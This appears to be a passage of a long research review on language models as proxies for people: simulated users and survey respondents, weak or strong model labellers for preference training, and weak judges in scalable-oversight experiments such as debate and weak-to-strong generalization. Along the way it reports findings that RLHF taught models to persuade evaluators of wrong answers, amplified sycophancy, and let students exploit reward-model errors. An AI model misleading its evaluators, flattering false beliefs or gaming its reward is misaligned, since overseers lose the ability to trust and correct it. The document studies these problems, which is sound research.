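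In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on survey data from many groups, using the share of each group that chose each answer. This cut the distance from people's answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best untrained methods. The distance measure accounts for how far apart two answers are on the scale, so mistaking "agree" for "strongly agree" counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for "strongly disagree". Training on only the typical answer teaches a model nothing about how people differ, as the fine-tuned juror model showed.

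### Models trained on users' messages

A simulated user has to write text rather than choose from a survey's fixed answers. Naous and colleagues trained two models to write the person's side of a conversation with ChatGPT, using 343,951 real conversations. The models received the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b started from Llama base models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

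Both were closer to real users than GPT-4o was on all six tests of how a simulated user writes and behaves, even though the researchers had told GPT-4o to be brief and make the occasional typo. A program that detects AI-written text rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human on average, compared with 79% for UserLM-1b's messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation when the real user had.

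To separate the effects of size and training, we can compare how well each model predicted what users wrote in a second collection of conversations. Perplexity measures this, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones.

| | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 53.5 | 40.9 |
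| Assistant | 20.8 | 36.3 |
| Base model trained on users' messages | 10.3 | 7.4 |

The smaller model predicted users better than the larger one only among the assistants, so size alone doesn't explain the larger model's worse predictions. Assistant training is a likelier cause. When Naous and colleagues applied the same training on users' messages to the assistants instead of the base models, the small model scored 18.5 and the large one 27.3, where lower is better. But the two assistants come from different Llama releases, and differences in how Meta post-trained them could explain the gap. The assistants scored about the same, 26.1 and 26.2, on conversations like those in the training set when they weren't given the summary of what the user wanted.

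Training on users' messages mattered more than model size. It cut the 8-billion-parameter base model's perplexity by more than 80%, while going from the small user model to the large one cut it by 28%. The choice of data and method matters too. An earlier user model of the same size as UserLM-8b, trained on about 95,000 conversations, had a perplexity of 30.2, about four times UserLM-8b's.

In both pairs of assistants that Naous and colleagues compared, GPT-4o against GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama against the smaller, the larger model did better on three of the six tests and worse on three. These scores are more evenly balanced than their claim that better assistants make worse simulators suggests. After training on users' messages, the larger model did better on all six. They expect bigger models and more data to bring further gains, contrary to the argument for weaker models.

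The untrained base models did worse than the assistants in Naous and colleagues' study. This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues, who compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on real dialogues and found that the base models imitated users better. In one dialogue, the person had a private list of wishes for a day out, and the assistant opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model both replied that they were fine, while the post-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were safe from COVID. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues always supplied at least one earlier message from each speaker, while Naous and colleagues also tested opening messages, where the base models had no earlier conversation to draw on.

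These results don't show that a user model judges replies as users do. A GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% on mathematics and programming tasks when GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they had no real users attempt the same tasks. UserLM-8b often added demands that weren't part of the task, and the researchers had to filter its output for noise, so some of the drop may reflect faults that people don't have.

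### Simulated users and real ratings

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from simulated conversations with real people's ratings. In the study, 107 crowd workers held 909 conversations with nine assistants, either to solve a mathematics problem or to write a document, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users and, in a separate role, rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. The researchers averaged the ratings for each combination of assistant and problem difficulty or document type, which gave 27 averages for each task.

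When GPT-4o had only basic information about the user, its simulated ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile drawn from each person's real conversation raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The best profile for mathematics described only how the student interacted, such as message length and how often the student asked for clarification. Adding which concepts the student had grasped did not improve the match, which is another sign that models make little use of instructions about what a person doesn't know.

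The choice of model mattered less than the profile. Of the five models that played the users, GPT-4o had the highest correlation on mathematics, at 0.77, and three others had about 0.73. On documents, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest, at 0.74, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about 0.71. These rankings may be due to chance, because with only 27 averages, the true value behind a correlation of 0.77 could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.89.

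GPT-4o did better still when it rated the real conversations without playing a user. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing documents. Dou and colleagues chose it as the rater partly because of these correlations, so the figures may be slightly too high. The figures also describe averages, and individual people often disagreed. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point 42% of the time.

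### Which model to use

Strong chatbots have trouble answering as a layperson would, so the last premise of the argument for weaker models is partly right. But weak chatbots have trouble too, and a strong one can predict how laypeople's answers would split. As with surveys, a developer who needs only that split should ask the strongest model available for percentages, ideally with a few real results from similar questions in the prompt.

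A small model tuned on human data makes sense when the developer needs many individual replies of one kind and has real ones to train on. UserLM-1b is a good example. Its small size reduces the compute it needs, but it resembles users because of its training, and a larger base model with the same training would probably do better. The developer should keep some human answers out of the training data to check the result, and should train on the full range of answers if variety matters.

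Without such data, a base model is the better choice for varied, natural replies, as long as it has some real text to continue. Its replies sometimes drift off topic. Kang and colleagues reduced this problem by having a base model write several messages and a chatbot select one without rewriting it. The combination kept nearly all the base model's variety.

These methods are least proven for errors caused by a lack of knowledge, which matter most in the melatonin case. A strong model may be able to estimate how many people believe that a natural hormone can do no harm, but Kang and colleagues' idea of using such estimates to control what a simulated person knows is still untested. Naous and colleagues also did not test whether their user models would prefer the same answers as real users.

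## Weak and strong models as sources of training feedback

A model that answers exactly as the public would is a good proxy in a survey, but it can do harm as a source of training feedback. An assistant learns to produce whatever its labeller prefers, including answers that people like for bad reasons. A developer therefore has to decide what the feedback should represent before choosing a weak or a strong model to supply it.

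### What the feedback should represent

*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025) reprints a pair of replies from Anthropic's public collection of crowd workers' preferences. Someone asks why body weight affects alcohol tolerance. One reply says, briefly and confidently, that the body stores alcohol as fat, so tolerance depends on fat stores. The other says that heavier people may tolerate less, that the reasons are unclear, and that body composition may play a part. The crowd worker chose the confident reply, which is fluent but false. The body breaks alcohol down, mostly in the liver, and heavier people usually tolerate more because they have more water to dilute it. The hedged reply gets the direction of the effect wrong, but body composition does matter.

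If the feedback should represent what ordinary users like, the crowd worker's choice is valid data, and the best labeller is the one that best matches or predicts the public's taste for short, confident answers.

If the feedback should represent what better-informed users would endorse, the developer needs to know which reply people would choose after reading two sentences about how the body handles alcohol. Many would probably no longer choose the confident reply, though some might still find the other one too vague. A labeller predicting these choices has to know physiology and what people value in an answer.

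If the feedback should represent what experts consider correct, a doctor would want to reject both replies, but a forced choice doesn't allow that. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of model and human feedback, recommends trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

A weak model that shares the public's misconceptions could suit only the first of these aims, and only if it shares the relevant ones. Tao and Li's 125-million-parameter labeller did not share the relevant misconception here, since it chose the hedged reply. A model of that size has learned almost no physiology, so its choice probably depended on the wording or length of the replies.

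### Lay tastes in the trained model

A proxy that closely matches lay judgment also passes on preferences that have little to do with quality. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates crowd workers' feedback. Real crowd workers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time and the one containing a list 69% of the time. The simulated workers showed similar preferences, at 64% and 63%.

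The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of feedback. Its answers averaged 278 characters before this training. They grew to as many as 683 characters after training on the crowd workers' choices and 863 after training on the simulated choices.

Longer answers left more room for invention. When asked who made Berlin, the original model answered that the German people did. After training on human preferences, it gave a short history of the city that named Otto von Bismarck as mayor. After training on simulated preferences, it described tribes arriving around 2300 BC and a Roman conquest that gave the town the name "Berlinium". The instructions for crowd workers listed accuracy as a consideration, but they also included an estimate of no more than a minute per comparison, which leaves little time for checking facts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans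 via RLHF* (2024) found the same danger. Training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators of wrong answers, while rewarding correctness had fewer side effects.

### Labeller size and agreement with people

Lee and colleagues measured how a model's size affects its agreement with human preferences. They used three sizes of PaLM 2, Google's main model family at the time, to judge pairs of Reddit post summaries that people had already compared. The largest model agreed with people 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%. In an earlier study of the same data, people agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time. The models had a slightly easier test, because Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human rater felt confident. For ordinary preferences between summaries, larger models were clearly better proxies.

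The smallest labeller's lower agreement made surprisingly little difference in training. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time with the largest labeller and 68% with the smallest, a difference that could be due to chance. With human labels, the figure was 73%.

One reason may be that Lee and colleagues presented each pair of summaries in both orders and averaged the results, because small labellers were more easily swayed by which summary came first. A labeller that always prefers the first summary then produces a 50/50 label, which gives the reward model no useful signal but does not push it toward the worse summary.

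How the researchers used the feedback also mattered at least as much as which model gave it. When the smallest labeller scored each summary from 1 to 10 during training, instead of first being used to train a separate reward model, evaluators preferred the resulting model to the starting model 74% of the time.

### Small labellers trained on human choices

Tao and Li used much smaller models. They split Anthropic's preference data in half and trained a labeller on the human choices in one half. The labeller then chose between the answers in the other half, and they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter student model on its choices. For comparison, they trained the same student model on the human choices for the second half. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the students' answers, with higher scores being better. The student scored about 2.2 before this training.

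| Source of the labels | Learned from human choices first? | Student's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M | Yes | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | No, prompted only | 4.52 |
| People | | 4.63 |

Size made almost no difference among the three trained labellers, although Llama 3 8B has 64 times as many parameters as OPT-125M. GPT-4 came last, but it was the only model not trained on the human choices, so its score is weak evidence on whether greater capability makes a labeller worse. Across five repeats with different splits of the data, the small labeller averaged 4.81 and human labels averaged 4.67, a small gap that could be chance. The small labeller came out ahead with all seven student models that Tao and Li tried, but the two kinds of training were about even when GPT-4 compared the students' answers on 100 prompts.

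OPT-125M agreed with people on only 60.6% of the pairs. To test whether its errors mattered, Tao and Li made a second set of labels that disagreed with people equally often, but on randomly chosen pairs. The student trained on the random set scored only 3.91. Most of OPT-125M's disagreements with people were on pairs of similar quality, and the scoring model scored OPT-125M's choice higher in 44% of the disagreements.

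This suggests why such a labeller can match the people it learned from. It learns what about 50,000 human choices have in common and loses individual slips and quirks, so its labels are probably closer to an average of many raters than to the labels of one additional rater. If so, the method works by removing lay raters' noise, whereas the argument for weaker models is that they reproduce it.

### Keeping the confident labels

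A small labeller's confidence is also informative. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small labeller on human choices, as Tao and Li had, but had it give each answer a score. The usual reward-model formula turns the gap between the two scores into p, the labeller's probability for its preferred answer, and the pair receives the weight

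2p − 1

A pair that the labeller labels with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.9, and one labelled with 50% confidence has a weight of zero. A simpler version trains the student only on the 30% of labels with the highest confidence.

The table compares both versions with human labels for the entire dataset. OPT-125M labelled data for a 1.3-billion-parameter student, and Qwen2.5-0.5B did so for a 7-billion-parameter student. Each figure is the percentage of the trained student's answers that a reward model scored higher than the same student's answers before preference training.

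| Labeller family and data | All human labels | Most confident 30% | Weighted labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT, harmlessness | 69.2 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| OPT, helpfulness | 70.2 | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| OPT, both | 71.9 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 65.7 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 58.5 | 58.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen, both | 72.7 | 71.3 | 75.2 |

Afzali and colleagues report that the selected labels beat full human annotation. Compared with human labels for the whole dataset, the selected labels do clearly better on harmlessness, tie on helpfulness, and do worse on the combined data. The weighted labels beat human labels in five of the six rows and needed human choices for only 30% of the pairs. With human choices for 20%, the weighted method still scored higher, at 70.3% against 69.7%, but each figure comes from a single training run, so a gap that small is weak evidence of a difference.

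Confidence weighting also changes whose preferences count. If the labeller has learned that 65 of 100 adults would choose the false melatonin answer, the pair has a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.9 for a pair on which 95 would agree. This gives a cleaner training signal, but a pair counts for less the more people disagree about it.

### Why a better student does not show a better proxy

A reward model or GPT-4 graded the students in both studies, so the scores measure how highly another model rated them. They don't show that small models represent people as well as people do. The comparison in the table may also be uneven. Afzali and colleagues first trained each student to imitate the answers its own labeller had chosen, and seem to have measured improvement from there. If the small labeller chose worse answers, its student started lower and had more room to improve.

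In the same paper, Afzali and colleagues repeated Tao and Li's method with less human data. The small labellers then agreed with people on only 52% to 53% of pairs from the combined dataset, barely better than chance. Yet students trained on their labels scored slightly higher than students trained on human labels, averaging 61.2% against 59.9% for OPT and 68.1% against 67.3% for Qwen across four student sizes. If labels that hardly agree with people can train a student this well, the student's score cannot measure how well the labels represent people.

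Having people grade the trained assistants does not show whether the labeller represents people. Lee and colleagues trained assistants to avoid harmful replies, and human evaluators judged 88% of replies harmless when the training labels came from the large PaLM 2 model, compared with 76% when they came from people. Yet the model's labels had matched people's choices on only about 70% of the harmlessness pairs. People can therefore prefer an assistant whose labeller often disagreed with them. To find out whether a labeller represents people, a developer has to compare its labels with new people's labels for the same pairs.

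### Random noise and shared bias

Whether a labeller's errors have a pattern is important for training, but agreement with people's labels doesn't measure this. Suppose most people prefer one answer in each of many pairs, and two labellers each match the majority on 60% of labels. The noisy labeller errs at random, so every label on every pair has a 60% chance of being right. The biased labeller always picks the longer answer, which the majority prefers in 60% of the pairs.

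If each labeller labels every pair 100 times, the noisy labeller picks the answer most people prefer about 60 times per pair, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so that answer wins the vote on about 97% of pairs. The biased labeller gives the same answer all 100 times. It is still right on the same 60% of pairs and always wrong when most people prefer the shorter answer, and even 10,000 labels per pair would not change that.

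In practice, developers often collect only one label per pair, so training the reward model averages across similar pairs by fitting one rule to all of them. Random errors follow no rule, so they mainly shrink the differences in reward. If a quarter of labels flip at random, a preference that 95% of raters share looks like one that 72.5% share. The best-fitting gap in rewards falls from about 2.9 to 1.0, but the better answer still has the higher reward. For close preferences, the developer needs roughly four times as many labels to be equally sure which answer is better.

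*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how random labels affect the accuracy of a reward model with 8 billion parameters. When a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones, the model scored 80% on a standard benchmark, close to the score of a model trained on clean labels. When all the labels were random, it scored 53%, about chance.

A reward model learns a bias that raters share because the bias is systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this point to human raters under stress. If working conditions push most raters in the same direction, averaging their labels doesn't remove the shift, even when no rater influences another. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and has no data yet, but the same statistics apply when models supply the labels. When a single model supplies all of them, its biases affect every label.

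Tao and Li's random labels did more harm than the small labeller's patterned errors because random errors also spoil the easy pairs, where one answer is clearly better, while the small labeller erred mostly on close ones. This is consistent with the point above, since a patterned error does little harm when the two answers are nearly equal but a lot when it favours confident falsehoods.

A proxy's bias matters more in preference training than when the proxy only extends a sample of human ratings. In the latter case, the human ratings correct the bias, but preference training has no such correction unless the developer adds one.

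### Adding noise on purpose

Noise averages out only with enough data, and AlpacaFarm shows what can happen without it. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three crowd workers about as often as another crowd worker did (65% against 66%). But it was far more consistent than people, which made the simulated training unrealistic.

With 10,000 pairs of human labels, students improved at first, then got worse as they optimised harder for the reward. This decline, called over-optimisation, happens because the reward model is an imperfect estimate of what people want. The student eventually gains reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, students showed no such decline. A developer using those labels for a trial run would have concluded that it was safe to train for much longer.

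Dubois and colleagues therefore made their simulation noisier. They used 13 simulated annotators, built from three OpenAI models and various prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The simulation then showed the same rise and fall they had seen with people. Most of the effect came from the random flips, and 25% was the lowest flip rate they tried that produced it.

This seems to support the argument that a less reliable model makes a more human-like proxy, although the more faithful simulation also trained the worse student. Crowd workers judged the students by comparing each one's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

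| Training feedback | Share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 noisy simulated annotators | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Crowd workers | 55% |

The noisy simulation was good for choosing a training method, since its ranking of methods and models had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking under human feedback. Developers need realistic noise to find out how well a method will work with real labels, but they are better off without it when their goal is to train a good assistant. A strong model and a random number generator can supply this noise, so a weak labeller is not required.

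The crowd workers' labels were also noisy, but the student trained on them was the best. This may be partly because the same pool of workers supplied the labels and judged the results, so the student had learned its judges' preferences. The workers were also an unusual group of laypeople, because the researchers had kept the 16 of 34 applicants who agreed most with the researchers themselves.

### How training amplifies a shared bias

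Training can turn a moderate bias in the labels into a strong one in the assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose training maximises reward while keeping the assistant close to the starting model. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to

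(old probability of y) × exp(β r(y))

where r(y) is the reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Every extra unit of reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds by exp(β).

In the melatonin example, suppose the starting model gives an answer like A, with the false claim, 30% of the time and one like B otherwise. Because 65 of 100 adults prefer A, A's reward is higher than B's by ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. Training raises the share of false answers from 30% to 44% with β = 1, and to 90% with β = 5. A labeller that represented these adults perfectly would produce the same results. If the labeller instead chose B 95% of the time, the share would fall to about 2% even with β = 1.

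Whether the reward favours agreeing with the user or correcting them depends on the average strength of raters' preferences, so counting the pairs each side wins can mislead. If raters favour the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average log-odds are (9 × 0.20 − 4.60)/10, or −0.28. The reward then favours correcting the user, even though agreement wins in 90% of the pairs. A few strong rejections of dangerous flattery can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, but a labeller that cannot recognise the dangerous cases will not supply those rejections.

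Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies scored higher on average and rarer on the others. Because the others were the majority, optimising for human preferences often made the answers more truthful.

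Raters may reward agreement with a user because it feels kind, or because they share the user's false belief. A weak labeller that holds popular misconceptions would also reward agreement for the second reason, while a strong one could recognise the error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suspect that sycophancy is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, but they have not tested this.

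They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. This change is a penalty on replies that agree with a false belief. In the melatonin example, a penalty of 0.62 would keep the share of false answers at 30%. To apply the penalty, a developer has to detect which beliefs are false, and a labeller that shares those beliefs cannot detect them.

### Simulated users as training partners

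Close resemblance to ordinary people is more clearly useful in a user simulator than in a labeller. The assistant has to learn to handle the mistakes and vagueness that a simulated user produces, whereas a labeller's mistakes mislead it.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter chatbot told to play a user. The other was the same chatbot after further training on real users' messages, the approach that had produced more realistic users in the UserLM study. Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply at each turn.

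People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the starting assistant 58.1% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing chatbot to the starting assistant 50.6% of the time, so they noticed no improvement from that training. When the two trained assistants were compared directly, the one trained with the simulator won 57.3% of the time. Suh and colleagues think that role-playing chatbots are too cooperative and predictable to prepare an assistant for people who withhold information or phrase things confusingly.

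They also varied the simulator's size, this time using three language models to judge the assistants' replies on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The role-playing simulators in this table were told to show traits such as impatience, which had made them more useful.

| Simulator | Parameters | Wins against the starting assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-playing, Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 61.3% |
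| Role-playing, Qwen3 | 14 billion | 60.0% |
| Role-playing, Qwen3 | 32 billion | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 75.0% |

Using a more capable chatbot to role-play the user did not reliably improve results, which fits the suspicion that general ability does not make a chatbot behave more like a user. But it did not make results worse either, and among the fine-tuned simulators the largest was clearly the best. Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator did at least as well as the largest role-player. Fine-tuning helped most in open-ended work such as creative writing and had no clear advantage in mathematics or programming, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

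In every version of the experiment, Suh and colleagues had the same two language models, rather than the simulated users, score the conversations. These judges could see the user's underlying goal. A developer can likewise have a lay proxy play the user and a better-informed model or an expert judge the replies. The assistant could then practise with a simulated user who believes it is impossible to take too much melatonin, and earn its reward for correcting the mistake.

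## Weak models in the place of human overseers

AI systems may eventually outperform every available expert on some tasks. People would then have to judge work that they could neither do nor fully check. Researchers call methods for judging such work scalable oversight. To test these methods, they need a judge that knows less than the model being judged, and they often use a weaker language model.

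A weak model that stands in for a human overseer has to do more than one that stands in for a survey respondent. It represents a non-expert who is trying to find the right answer with help, so it has to respond to arguments and advice as a person would.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed studying the problem in advance, on tasks where a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The proposal is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between theirs. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model by any method they like except asking the experts, who only check the result at the end. In the melatonin case, people without medical training would question a model until they trusted its advice, and doctors would then grade that advice.

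*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such experiments. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while answering either exam questions from MMLU or questions about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to read.

| | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
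| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The experiment was simpler than Cotra's proposal. Answer keys replaced experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question. The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth participant from each group for scoring too high alone (84% and 89%), since someone who beats the model unaided isn't a non-expert in the sense the design requires.

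Help made people more confident as well as more accurate. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy justified. The group's combined vote was wrong on 19% of the exam questions where it reached the maximum confidence of 99%. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same three roles to software. A user who can't reliably check code describes a program in ordinary language, and an expert who didn't help produce the result evaluates it.

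### People and models as judges of the same debates

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Replacing the non-expert with a weaker model makes them much faster, but it assumes that weak models and non-experts are misled by the same arguments, benefit from the same help, and are equally well calibrated. A model could match a non-expert's unaided accuracy and still differ in all these ways.

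*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best check, because it used both weaker models and non-expert humans as judges. Two copies of a strong model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but saw the debaters' quotations, which a program had checked against the text. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

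| | People | Model judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both human and model judges. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for humans but only 6 for models. A researcher with only model judges would have correctly concluded that debate works better, but would have estimated its advantage at 22 points instead of the 10 found with human judges.

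People who judged debates were underconfident, while GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model judge, was overconfident. Human confidence was therefore a useful filter. In debates where the judge asked no questions, Khan and colleagues kept only the human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence. This left 65% of the debated questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes remained more than 98% sure even when swapping the order of the answers reversed its verdict.

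Khan and colleagues infer that people and models find different arguments persuasive. They rated debaters by how often model judges sided with them. By these ratings, a debater built on Claude 2.1 should beat one built on GPT-3.5 in about 69% of debates. But when people judged debates in which each debater faced a copy of itself, the results for the two were very similar. This evidence is indirect, since people never judged the two debaters against each other.

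Human judges were more accurate than any of the models, and model accuracy rose with ability, so the weakest models were the furthest from human accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also the judge most swayed by the order of the answers, and it lost accuracy when debates ran beyond two rounds. The human judges were better than typical laypeople, though, because the researchers had kept 21 of 30 recruits for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was as capable as the debaters and was a non-expert only in that it couldn't see the story.

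### Nine tasks without human judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks and used only models as judges, to save money and time. The study took about 5 million model calls. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so its only possible disadvantage was lower ability. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, the weakest, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

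Debate again led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. The table compares debate with letting the judge answer alone. It omits the image task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could attempt and where debate made no significant difference.

| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Judge sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
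| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The conclusion about debate therefore depends on which model represents the human. Kenton and colleagues argue that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from the debates and that Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters, so they rely on the two judges of intermediate strength. The results from those judges suggest that debate helps slightly or not at all when nothing is hidden from the judge. Relying on them is sensible, but without human verdicts nobody can tell whether these two models respond to a debate as people do.

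They also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it thought correct. On text tasks with nothing hidden, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time. A judge that always agreed would also score 84% but catch none of the consultant's mistakes. The model judges came close to this, since they found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the consultant faced an opponent, the judges caught many more of its wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones.

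The judges' mistakes seem to differ from people's. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. Khan and colleagues found invalid logic in only 2% of people's wrong verdicts, while in 67% the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly. Their debates were about stories, which demand less formal logic than puzzles, so the comparison is loose. But better debaters would probably have corrected many of the human errors, whereas the model often erred even when given a good argument.

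Kenton and colleagues list the lack of human judges as a limitation of their study and call for experiments that include them. They also suspect that post-training prepares models to answer questions directly but gives them little practice at judging debates. Human judges may not have this weakness.

### A weak judge that supplies the reward

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a use closer to training, where a developer could use a weaker judge's labels as rewards. A strong model solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution, and the judge labels the solution right or wrong. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model first says whether it agrees with the solution and why.

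The table shows how much this critic improved the labels, on a 100-point score that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. It also shows how many more problems the strong model could solve than the judge, and how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict in a debate.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gap in problems solved (points) | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checked |
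| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 8.5 | 14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | 8.7 | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 13.2 | −0.2 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 50.0 | 14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 31.7 | 15.7 | 100% |

The critic helped in three pairings, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and made no clear difference in the other two. A simpler prompt halved the gain in the first row to 7.3 points, but the gain remained significant. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

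Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a gain, so the five pairings cannot show which condition matters more.

A lay overseer would often be unable to meet the second condition. The Qwen judge that gained most on code could solve 65% of the competition problems by itself, so it could test a critic's counterexample, while someone who can't program has to decide whom to believe. These judges are better proxies for a competent programmer supervising a brilliant one than for a lay overseer. The study included no human judges, and nobody trained a model on the labels.

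### The weak-to-strong analogy

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied weak supervisors that, unlike judges in debates, get no help from a stronger model. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. The small model represents people who supervise a system that knows more than they do.

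If the weak model's accuracy is w, the strong model's accuracy after training on weak labels is s, and its accuracy after training on correct labels is c, then the share of the gap recovered is

(s − w) / (c − w)

If the weak model gets 60% right, for example, and the strong model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the share of the gap recovered is 0.5. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to favor its own confident answers over the labels. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

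Burns and colleagues raise two strong objections to their own analogy. Weak models may make different types of errors from human supervisors, and a strong model that can predict human mistakes may imitate them especially easily. In the melatonin example, a model trained on lay labels could learn to answer as the public would, but it has been trained much less to predict a small model's mistakes. The experiments may therefore make weak supervision look safer than it is.

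They add that strong models' training text already includes examples of people doing most of the test tasks well, whereas a future system's training text may have no examples of its superhuman skills, which may make those skills harder to draw out. To check whether these differences matter, they suggest having third-graders supervise today's strongest models.

The supervisor's confidence matters too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's performance that depend largely on how accurate the weak model is on new cases and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If people are underconfident where models are overconfident, as in the debates about stories, a strong model may learn different things from people than from weak models.

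### Matching only the gap in ability

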